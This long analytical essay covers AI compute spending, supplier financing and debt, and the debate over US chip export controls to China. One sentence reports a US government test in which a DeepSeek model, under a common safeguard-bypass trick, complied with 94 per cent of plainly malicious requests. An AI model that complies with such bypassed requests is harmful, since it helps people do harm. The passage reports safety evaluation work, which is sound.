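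OpenAI has made the largest commitments. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. By February 2026 the company's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). OpenAI therefore needs about seven times that revenue to cover the average year's commitments, or investors and lenders to fund the difference.

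Anthropic started smaller. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan for American infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors later committed to the plan. The deals in the securities filing that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 total $782 billion to $807 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

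Other published totals are lower. Reuters reported $518 billion in September from a confidential draft, and Fortune counted $542 billion to $567 billion. The higher total mixes firm obligations with optional ones, so it isn't all fixed debt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against reading a similar estimate that way. On the figures that Tom's Hardware lists, Anthropic owes Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $431 billion, a little over half the higher total, that it can't avoid paying unless someone defaults or breaks the contract.

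The hyperscalers are paying for most of the construction. Kress said in August that analysts and companies expected the five largest to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) puts spending by the four largest at about $700 billion and close to $1 trillion for those years.

| Date | Forecast or commitment | Position in early December 2026 |
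|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Nvidia: $500 billion of spending on its best chips in 14 months | About $492 billion of total revenue by the end of January 2027, if the current quarter goes to plan |
| November 2025 | Nvidia: industry spends $3–4 trillion a year by the end of the decade | Too early to judge; five hyperscalers are spending nearly $800 billion in 2026 |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI: about $1.4 trillion over eight years | Contract with Oracle worth around $300 billion; Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio |
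| November 2025 | Anthropic: $50 billion of US infrastructure | Lenders have committed nearly all of it |
| August 2026 | Nvidia: $108 billion of revenue in the next quarter | $115.8 billion |
| August 2026 | Nvidia: 70 per cent growth in the year to January 2028 | Raised to 75 per cent in November |
| August 2026 | Five hyperscalers: $1.3 trillion of capital spending in 2027 | Some investors now expect 2027 to be the peak |
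| October 2026 | Anthropic: deals worth $782–807 billion, including options | Suppliers have yet to deliver most of the capacity |

### Do people want this much AI?

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers facing usage limits and outages, and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that some businesses had switched to competitors as a result. Dario Amodei said the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth and got about eightyfold, according to AI Productivity, which cited a CNBC report. That figure can't refer to revenue, which rose fourteenfold in the first half of the year, though even that is unusually fast for a company that was already making over a billion dollars in six months. Within a year, the number of organisations paying Anthropic at least $100,000 annually grew from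 under 1,000 to almost 12,000 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026)).

A queue for AI services can exaggerate demand. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said that AI companies would rather limit each customer's use than raise prices, and anything sold too cheaply will have a queue. But Anthropic isn't selling its service at a loss. After the cost of serving customers, it kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

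Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz said this was not good growth. Even so, four such quarters in a row would more than quadruple revenue. He attributes the slowdown partly to stronger models from OpenAI and others. If he's right, much of the usage Anthropic would have gained went to competitors, which need chips to serve it.

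Customers are also paying attention to how much they spend on AI. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it advertised a cost per task about 40 per cent below that of Opus 5. The Business Times cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 95 per cent of organisations saw no measurable return on AI after six months. The study dates from July 2025, before most of the growth in Anthropic's sales, so it is a poor guide to the returns businesses get from AI now.

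According to Anthropic's accounts, at most 27 per cent of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers. At least 66 per cent went on training, research and its own use of Claude. So most of Anthropic's demand for chips comes from its own work, and the company is betting that better models will bring in more money. If its managers stopped believing that, its need for chips could fall sharply even if it kept all its customers.

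### Who can pay for it?

Anthropic can pay its bills today. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter. But its bills will get much bigger. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. That is 2.2 times Anthropic's annualised second-quarter revenue and 1.5 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Two more quarters of 45 per cent growth would bring revenue to about $141 billion a year, enough to cover those deals with some left for other expenses. If revenue stays at its present level, Anthropic will have to use up its cash or renegotiate.

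The hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, but their AI revenue is far below their spending. Microsoft and Amazon, the only two that disclose AI revenue, report a combined $60 billion to $70 billion a year, against around $400 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to The Business Times.

Comparing those two figures directly is a bit unfair, because a data centre earns money for years. But even spread over five years, the $400 billion comes to $80 billion a year, which is more than the two companies' current AI revenue. That covers only one year's building and excludes electricity and staff. Some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, and many of the chips the companies bought in 2026 have barely started earning money, so the gap will narrow, but it is still far from closing.

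Companies increasingly borrow to fill the funding gap. Hyperscalers issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026.

In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. Its main evidence was a $34.5 billion loan package for Google's AI chips (TPUs), which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the protected debt and asked 8.5 per cent on the unprotected $4.5 billion. Private lenders were therefore willing to take some risk on Anthropic directly, but 87 per cent of the debt had Broadcom's protection.

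Chip and AI shares then sold off. In the month to 23 October, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 14 per cent and CoreWeave, the largest listed neocloud, lost more than 38 per cent. The index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November added to the losses. His reinstatement on 23 November brought a rally that lasted about a day, and AI shares fell again on 4 December.

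Falling share prices don't show that customers want less AI. The server makers Dell and HPE both raised their forecasts in late November, but their shares fell. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* said investors were worried about the cost of building AI, so good earnings no longer reassured them. The sell-off matters for demand mainly because it makes money harder to raise.

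This has affected neoclouds most. CoreWeave has about $35 billion of debt, and in late November the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18 per cent. A company that borrowed $100 million for chips at that rate and repaid it over four years would pay about $37 million a year, roughly 30 per cent more than the $29 million it would pay at 5.75 per cent. Rents for Nvidia's B300 chips have risen by twice that percentage, so a neocloud with full data centres could in principle cover the higher payments. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all. Joseph Zidle, a strategist quoted in Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can't Seem to Find Its Footing*, called credit investors "the lifeblood of this AI trade" and said they were getting very nervous.

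### How solid are the orders?

The companies' case looks strongest on orders. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the October quarter. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that, up 71 per cent in a year, and neoclouds, industry and other businesses for $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier (Tom's Hardware). Kress put the cloud industry's backlog (work that customers have signed for but not yet received) at $2.5 trillion, up from about $2 trillion three months before, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026).

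Nvidia is also backing its forecast with its own money. By the end of October, it had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, mostly for memory, other components and factory capacity. Suppliers want such promises because an idle chip factory can ruin its owner, and they have little patience with a customer who only says it will need a hundred times more. If demand falls short of the forecast, Nvidia will have to pay for parts it can't sell. It is due to pay $272 billion by January 2028 and $118 billion after that, so a fall in demand in 2028 would be costly.

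These figures are less independent than they seem. If Anthropic agrees to rent computing power from a cloud company, the agreement is counted in both Anthropic's commitments and the cloud company's backlog. The cloud company then raises its capital spending and orders chips from Nvidia, which orders more memory. Five sets of figures now reflect the same expectation about Anthropic's future revenue. Oracle's contract with OpenAI and Anthropic's deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $569 billion, nearly a quarter of the $2.5 trillion backlog if Kress counted them in full. Kress estimates that leading AI labs account for only about 15 per cent of data-centre revenue in 2026, but they appear to account for a larger share of the backlog.

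Some companies also ordered more than they needed. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is renting Nvidia chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The deal includes all the available computing power at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis (Enterprise DNA (2026)). Meta has also started selling spare capacity.

Doubters have a fair point that these companies overestimated their own needs. But Anthropic took the spare chips and is due to pay about $3.1 billion a month for them once all are delivered, so the industry as a whole had no surplus. Either side can cancel the contract with 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic grows less than expected, this will probably be the first large bill it cuts.

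### When suppliers finance their customers

Some orders exist because the seller helped to pay for them. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and can show investors strong growth, although none of the money came from an outside customer. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent, the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make, so the chipmaker has in effect spent that much for a stake that it values at $10 billion.

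A chipmaker's investment in a developer that buys its chips can still be a good one if the developer's customers later pay enough for its services. In that case, the chipmaker has only supplied capital early. Otherwise, the developer stops ordering chips when the investments stop, and the chipmaker loses sales just as its stake loses value.

Nvidia has invested or promised to invest nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Brushes Off 'Circular Financing' Fears After Massive Sales Beat*. It also supports customers in ways that need no cash up front. By late October it had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including as much as $105 billion for the Ohio campus that OpenAI plans to use. It has agreed to buy, through April 2032, computing power that CoreWeave fails to sell, starting with an order worth $6.3 billion. Under a further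 $32 billion of agreements, Nvidia guarantees neoclouds a minimum rental income in return for a share of that income.

Other chip suppliers besides Nvidia are also investing in their customers. Google is investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which rents Google's chips (Ojha, in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*). AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with chips expected to cost more than $20 billion (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026)).

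Kress answered the criticism in August: "We know some will call this circular financing. We see it differently." She argued that AI labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit ratings can support, so without help they couldn't buy the computing power their customers want. On the neocloud deals, she said that Nvidia makes no loans and "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. Observer's *Jensen Huang's Answer to the 'A.I. Bubble' Talk* (2026) points out that this answer sidesteps the question about Nvidia's investments in its customers. She also didn't address what happens if the rent falls below the minimum that Nvidia has guaranteed.

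The sums are too small to explain most of Nvidia's sales. Even if the labs spent all $50 billion on Nvidia chips in a single year, that would be about 12 per cent of the $424 billion Nvidia expects to make in its current fiscal year. The guarantees are larger, but they mostly affect future buildings and chips, and Nvidia had paid nothing on them by 25 October. So supplier financing casts more doubt on the orders for 2027 and 2028 than on the revenue Nvidia has already reported.

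Outsiders may soon be able to see how much of the demand depends on Nvidia's financial support. In November Kress said that Nvidia would look more closely at which companies it helps, and that its neocloud commitments take effect only if the operator finds its own financing and gets the chips running. For customers who miss their deadlines, she said, "Our guarantee doesn't exist anymore" (Observer's *Nvidia's Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026)). If neoclouds keep buying at the same rate under these terms, their demand didn't depend on Nvidia's support. If their orders drop while hyperscalers' orders hold up, it probably did. Other warning signs would be Nvidia having to pay out on its guarantees, customers taking longer to pay, and chips that Nvidia has sold but nobody is renting.

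### Chips that have nowhere to go

Electricity limits how many chips companies can use, even if they want and can afford more. In April the head of a cloud infrastructure firm said that all the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Tech Brew. Satya Nadella was already worried in November 2025 that Microsoft would have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". When Nvidia does help customers now, it prioritizes land, power and the building shell.

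Local opposition makes this harder. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted about $200 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections that day would bring tighter regulation.

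A power shortage delays chip purchases more than it prevents them, and it can raise the price buyers will pay. Nvidia claims that Blackwell does ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so a company that can get only 100 megawatts has a strong reason to fill its building with the newest chips. But if data center construction falls far enough behind chip deliveries, customers will have large stocks of unused chips that lose value every month, and they will stop ordering. Nvidia's sales would look healthy until shortly before that happened.

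### The railway comparison and 2028

The Business Times sets out the historical case made by those who doubt the forecasts. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors. Telecommunications companies invested about $500 billion in networks in the late 1990s, and by 2001 only a few per cent of the fibre they had laid in America was in use. The internet did eventually need that fibre, but demand came too late for WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of others, which had already failed.

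In 2001 most of the new fibre lay unused, whereas rents for old Hopper chips are rising, which shows that the industry doesn't have an equivalent glut yet. But fibre lasts for decades, and investors who bought it cheaply from bankrupt companies did very well. A chip may be profitable to run for only two to five years, so if companies build too early, much of what they bought will be obsolete before demand catches up.

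The investor Michael Burry made a related accusation in November 2025. He said cloud companies would understate depreciation (the yearly fall in the value of their equipment) by $176 billion through 2028 because they assume that chips last longer than they do. The Hopper rents are evidence against his claim while the shortage lasts.

Huang responds to talk of a bubble by saying that AI data centres now recover their costs in under a year. He didn't say what prices or usage he assumed, and the claim can't be true of the average data centre. If it were, $400 billion of spending by Microsoft and Amazon would soon bring in more than $400 billion a year, six times the AI revenue they report. The claim may be true of some data centres that are fully booked at today's high rents.

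Anthropic was more careful in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, telling investors that future demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Demand from its own customers supports that claim for 2026. Anthropic is guessing that it will still be true in 2033, when its contract with Google ends, and has committed more than $100 billion to Google on the basis of that guess.

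Nvidia and the sceptical investors disagree less about the near future than the autumn's headlines suggested. John Belton of Gabelli Funds described a growing expectation among investors that hyperscalers' spending "maybe peaks next year, declines in '28". Nvidia's forecast of 75 per cent growth covers the year to January 2028, so both could be right. They disagree about Nvidia's prediction of $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year for the end of the decade. Spending would have to rise by another 32 to 45 per cent every year to get from $1.3 trillion in 2027 to that range by 2030. The signed contracts and Nvidia's supply agreements are good reasons to expect growth in 2027. For growth to continue in 2028 and after, AI companies will need far more revenue from customers outside the industry, and they will need it while their lenders are still willing to wait.

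## Why do Anthropic and OpenAI want tighter controls?

Both companies argue that computing power will largely decide which countries lead in AI, and that the United States should protect its advantage over China. Dario Amodei made Anthropic's case in January 2025, and the company has lobbied on the issue since. OpenAI has backed export controls for about as long but has said much less about them. In November 2026 it also argued that a lead in chips lets American developers work at a more careful pace.

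### Amodei's five premises

In the second half of *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei answered readers who took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. His argument has five premises:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will need millions of chips, costing tens of billions of dollars or more.
2. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. China won't be able to make enough good chips in that time.
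4. Well-enforced export controls can stop China from importing them.
5. A temporary American lead could become a lasting one, and it is safer with democracies than with the Chinese government.

If the first four are right, only America and its allies will have such AI for a while. If China gets the chips, both sides will have it, and Amodei thinks China could then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses.

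American developers do now work on roughly the scale he expected. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would pay for about a million chips running day and night. (Real rents differ, and Anthropic uses several makes of chip.)

But a company may need far fewer chips to get close to the best models than to build them first. Anthropic and OpenAI spend billions of dollars on compute. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled their models, according to the Bloomberg reporters Shepard and Eastland. A White House official said Moonshot had improperly used American models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly.

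There is still a year left before Amodei's dates pass, and progress in 2026 has made them more believable. In a policy document discussed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI reported early signs of AI systems helping to improve themselves. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, complains in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that such AI is always said to be two years away and that Anthropic has moved its date from 2026 to 2028. This is a little unfair, because in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic expects these systems to have arrived by 2028, which still allows for 2027.

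Ding has a better point about how long the AI could take to affect national power once it exists. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years, a lead of a year or two matters less, and the controls have more time to backfire by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic, however, thinks a government can put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years".

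Which of them is right probably depends on the use. A hacking unit can start using a program that finds flaws in other people's software almost immediately, whereas an army that wants AI to run its supply lines has to retrain people and replace equipment. Amodei's urgency therefore seems justified for cyberattacks and less so for the overall military balance, which is his main worry. (A reader replied under Ding's post that he had barely considered the possibility of AI improving itself very fast. If it does, past technologies may be a poor guide.)

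### Can the United States keep the chips out?

Amodei's claim about China's own production has held up best. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A year earlier, it had compared the two companies' chips by computing power per watt, which rose 14 per cent for Huawei between 2019 and 2024 and 167 per cent for Nvidia between 2020 and 2024. That comparison matters less because China can tolerate inefficient chips more easily than a shortage of them, given the cheap, abundant energy that Anthropic itself lists among China's strengths.

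Controls might also speed up Chinese chipmaking. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls. So Beijing already wanted Chinese-made chips, but Chinese AI companies may still have become more willing to buy them once they couldn't rely on American ones.

It is harder to judge whether controls can stop imports. In 2025 Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. The largest case Anthropic mentions is consistent with this: US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek's stock implies a price of $20,000 per chip. At that price, the servers would contain at most 125,000 chips, and probably fewer because servers have other expensive parts. Smuggling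 a million chips would take at least eight diversions of that size.

China got far more chips legally. According to Anthropic, Nvidia shipped about a million H20s there in 2024, and Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million before the US government restricted that chip in April 2025. But these totals overstate the computing power involved. On the performance ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, an H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H200's processing performance, so a million H20s are equivalent to about 150,000 H200s. H20s are better suited to running models than to training them, as Amodei noted when he called for a ban.

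Chinese companies also rented chips they couldn't import. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The rental rule of November 2026 is supposed to prevent this for large clusters. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule can apply even to chips already in place, if an operator starts using them to supply a lot of computing power to a Chinese company.

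The "well-enforced" controls in Amodei's argument have never really existed, so nobody can yet say whether they would work. Controls have also been hard to keep in place. Within eight months of restricting the H20, the US government was allowing exports of a much stronger chip. A strategy that needs years of steady enforcement could easily fail because of such reversals alone.

### Would a lead last, and who should have it?

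Amodei wrote only that a lead might last, because AI can help to build better AI. Anthropic was more confident in May 2026, arguing that a company with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to make its models efficient and gets further ahead. Anthropic's goal is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

That goal is consistent with Anthropic's own numbers, provided that Chinese developers can't take short cuts such as distillation. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with stronger controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Suppose that the two countries' training runs differ by the same factor, that both know the same methods, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses. China would then match any given American model once the requirement had fallen elevenfold, which would take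 about 21 months (log 11 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.73 years). If the compute in China's training runs also tripled every year, the delay would shrink to about 12 months (log 11 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.96 years).

So far the lead hasn't obviously grown. In January 2025 Amodei said DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026 Anthropic described the best American models as at least several months ahead. It says Chinese companies have kept up by relying on loopholes and distillation. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because Anthropic could cite a large gap as evidence that controls work and a small one as evidence that they need tightening. The new rental rule offers a better test. If Chinese developers lose their big overseas clusters in 2027 and still stay within a few months of American developers, compute matters less than Anthropic thinks.

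The claim that democracies should hold the lead rests on what the Chinese government already does with AI. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where state security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and some of those people may refuse, but powerful AI could remove the need for them.

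Ding also worries about surveillance, but he doubts that China keeping up in AI would lead to repression spreading around the world. People once expected the internet to make China democratic, and he thinks this fear repeats that mistake in reverse. He also disputes that China would make better use of equally good models than America would. For example, Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's military uses civilian technology less efficiently than America's does.

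I would add nothing to the case against Beijing's record, which is bad enough.

An American company or government with a lasting lead in AI would also need restraining, and Amodei's argument is weaker because his essay doesn't address how that would happen. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice he offers as one between all-powerful American AI and all-powerful Chinese AI.

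### What Anthropic would do with a lead

Anthropic's most concrete example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine several of them into an attack without human help. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. That month Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025.

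A head start like this protects people only if it lasts longer than the repairs. Suppose defenders need nine months to find the flaws, fix them and get customers to install the fixes. If attackers get a similar model after four months, they have five months to use it on unrepaired systems. If they get it after 12 months, those flaws have already been fixed.

Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Ding sees some merit in this argument, since China has rules on reporting software vulnerabilities to the state. But he says it is unclear whom those rules cover, and he isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

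Project Glasswing is good evidence that a company can use a lead for defence. It is weaker evidence for export controls, because Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, and controls would have given the same lead to a company that sold a similar model to everyone on the first day.

Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model can run at once. If each copy needs eight chips, a government with a million chips can run 125,000 copies, while one with 50,000 chips can run 6,250, even if it has stolen or distilled an equally good model. This argument for controls doesn't depend on America having better models, so it would still hold if distillation proved impossible to stop. How much protection the controls give depends on the task. Reading a whole population's messages takes a huge number of copies, but a few may be enough to find a way into a power company's network.

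### What Anthropic has asked for

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. It asked the government to close the "loophole" that let Nvidia sell H20s to China. It also wanted countries to sign agreements against smuggling before they could host certain data centres with more than 50,000 American chips (Export Compliance Daily, *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*, 2025). The proposals also included national-security testing of AI models (Jones, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, 2025).

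Its most detailed requests are in Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Diffusion Rule and not to pause it for changes, because Chinese companies would use any delay to stockpile chips. It also asked for three improvements:

- Countries in the middle tier could buy more chips if they had secure data centres and signed agreements to prevent smuggling.
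- Buyers in those countries could order fewer chips without a licence. The rule let through orders of up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, and didn't count them towards a country's limit. Ten shell companies could therefore have bought about 17,000 chips between them.
- BIS would get more money and staff for enforcement.

Some of the evidence in this submission was poor. Anthropic described an operation that smuggled 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million. That is about $226 each, and an H100 cost over $20,000, so they can't have been leading AI chips. Anthropic also mentioned a woman who hid processors in a fake baby bump, but the article it cited was about Intel processors for ordinary computers. Its figures on training were more relevant. Epoch AI found that the compute in Chinese training runs was growing threefold a year, compared with fivefold in America. But it also found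 that growth in China began to slow in late 2021, almost a year before the first controls, so something else must have started the slowdown.

Anthropic also made an economic argument. Chips and electrical equipment are scarce, so a data centre built abroad may mean one fewer in America, and some foreign governments offer enormous subsidies. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic compared the danger to America's loss of the solar panel and battery industries. This argument supports limiting sales to friendly countries as well as to China. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected to such broad limits because the rule imposed complicated restrictions on about 150 countries. The government withdrew the diffusion rule two weeks after Anthropic's submission.

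In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed much of the administration's final plan but still called for strict export controls. Amodei has also compared selling advanced chips to China to arming North Korea. In February 2026 he met Republican senators and then Elizabeth Warren, who announced the same day that she would introduce a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*.

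The North Korea comparison conveys Amodei's fear of military misuse, but chips, unlike weapons, are also useful to hospitals. The comparison therefore fits badly with his 2025 essay, in which he insisted that everyone, including people in China, should enjoy the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and that he only wanted to prevent military dominance.

For scientific discoveries, that is a fair reply to people who say that controls punish ordinary Chinese citizens. A drug that AI helps to discover in California can treat patients in Shanghai. The reply is weaker for everyday services. A Chinese clinic needs computing power to read its scans with AI, and a shortage that limits how many copies of an AI model can do military work also limits how many can do medical work. The controls do hurt ordinary people, and Amodei has to argue that the military danger justifies this.

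### Distillation, testing and talks with China

By July 2026, chip controls were one of three measures Amodei wanted. After the release of Kimi K3, some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply from Amodei, in which he denied ever asking for a ban. He pointed out that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about a model that China trains in secret for its army.

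Amodei proposed to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, to crack down on large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Distillation takes much less compute than training a model from scratch, so a Chinese company can use it to build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones but not past them. If he is right, chip controls without action on distillation would keep America ahead, but not by long enough to make the kind of repairs that Mythos made possible.

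The testing proposal addresses a different danger, that criminals or terrorists will use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tests would have to be worldwide to work, so Amodei needs cooperation from the Chinese government, whose supply of chips he wants to cut off. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China doesn't want AI-designed biological weapons either. Anthropic also argues that talks go better when America has a large lead.

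Ding thinks tighter chip controls will undermine those talks, particularly if chips are used to check that countries keep their promises. If China had to build its own chips, it would have few American ones to check. He accepts that the controls might be worth it, but wants Anthropic to admit the harm to the talks.

Anthropic's own evidence on Chinese AI developers' safety practices is a good reason to talk to them. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8 per cent. Chinese developers have often released their models for anyone to download. Chip controls might delay the next such model, but persuading developers to test for dangerous abilities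 before release would help even if the controls failed.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI was at first more interested in selling American AI abroad. In January 2025, its policy blueprint *AI in America* recommended making it easier to export advanced models to allies and partners (Axios, *OpenAI's new "blueprint"*, 2025). That March, the company told the administration that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls" (Stan, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, 2026).

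By September 2025 OpenAI was writing mainly about electricity. In *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), it pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, a third of America's total capacity. The following month OpenAI (2025) told the White House that America had added 51 gigawatts. Its September proposals included loan guarantees for AI companies that buy American-made chips, faster permits, and more chip exports to friendly countries, but no tighter chip controls on China. In October it even asked the White House to loosen some export rules so that it could do AI safety testing, Stan reports. A federal framework it proposed in June 2026 had a single line about strengthening export controls and didn't name China.

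These positions are compatible. A country can stay ahead by building more computing capacity or by selling its rival fewer chips, and OpenAI mostly wanted to build. In a letter about supplying computing power to the US government, OpenAI called compute "the most critical resource for a nation to determine its own future", which could support either policy.

OpenAI made its fuller argument in the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, which it announced on 5 November 2026 in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, the blueprint supports stronger controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. OpenAI argues that a chip advantage makes it easier for American developers to pace their work responsibly, and gives the United States and its allies more time for safety standards, oversight and international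 coordination. Politico had reported in October that OpenAI had gone quiet on the subject, but three weeks later, a week after the blueprint was announced, Bloomberg reported that the company had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls.

A developer that is 12 months ahead can spend three months on extra safety tests and still be nine months ahead, but one that is only two months ahead would fall behind. Anthropic makes a similar argument and adds that governments are less willing to regulate AI when they fear falling behind.

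But OpenAI's closest competitors are American. A long lead over Moonshot does little to reassure OpenAI's managers if Anthropic or Google is about to release a better model, and export controls don't affect competition between American companies. Many people building these systems seem to care about this problem. Willison (2026) notes that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer, and cites theoretical work by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors make a race more dangerous at low levels of capability but less so at high ones.

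Controls could also make China race harder. If its leaders believe Amodei's claim that a temporary lead might become permanent, they have a strong reason to spend more, take more risks and steal what they can't build. Anthropic replies that China was already competing and that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. That is reasonable if the controls produce a long lead. But if they only antagonize the Chinese government while Chinese developers stay a few months behind, the race will still be close, and there will be less goodwill for negotiating a way out of it.

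In its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) linked export controls to another use, a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. Under such a pause, companies would slow down by agreement, whatever each of them thought about the size of its lead. OpenAI's argument would be more convincing if American developers committed in advance to a similar but smaller slowdown, such as using three months of any 12-month lead for safety tests.

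## Why have chipmakers and cloud companies opposed tighter controls?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang disputes nearly every step of the argument that Anthropic and OpenAI make. He thinks China already has the computing power they want to keep from it, and that refusing to sell it American chips mostly helps Huawei. He defended this view at length in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Oracle and Microsoft mainly opposed limits on sales to countries other than China.

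### Does China have enough chips already?

Patel began by asking whether it would be dangerous for Chinese developers to train a model like Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model that finds weaknesses in software, and run millions of copies. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary capacity, and that China had plenty of it. He said the controls could prevent what Patel feared only if China had no compute at all.

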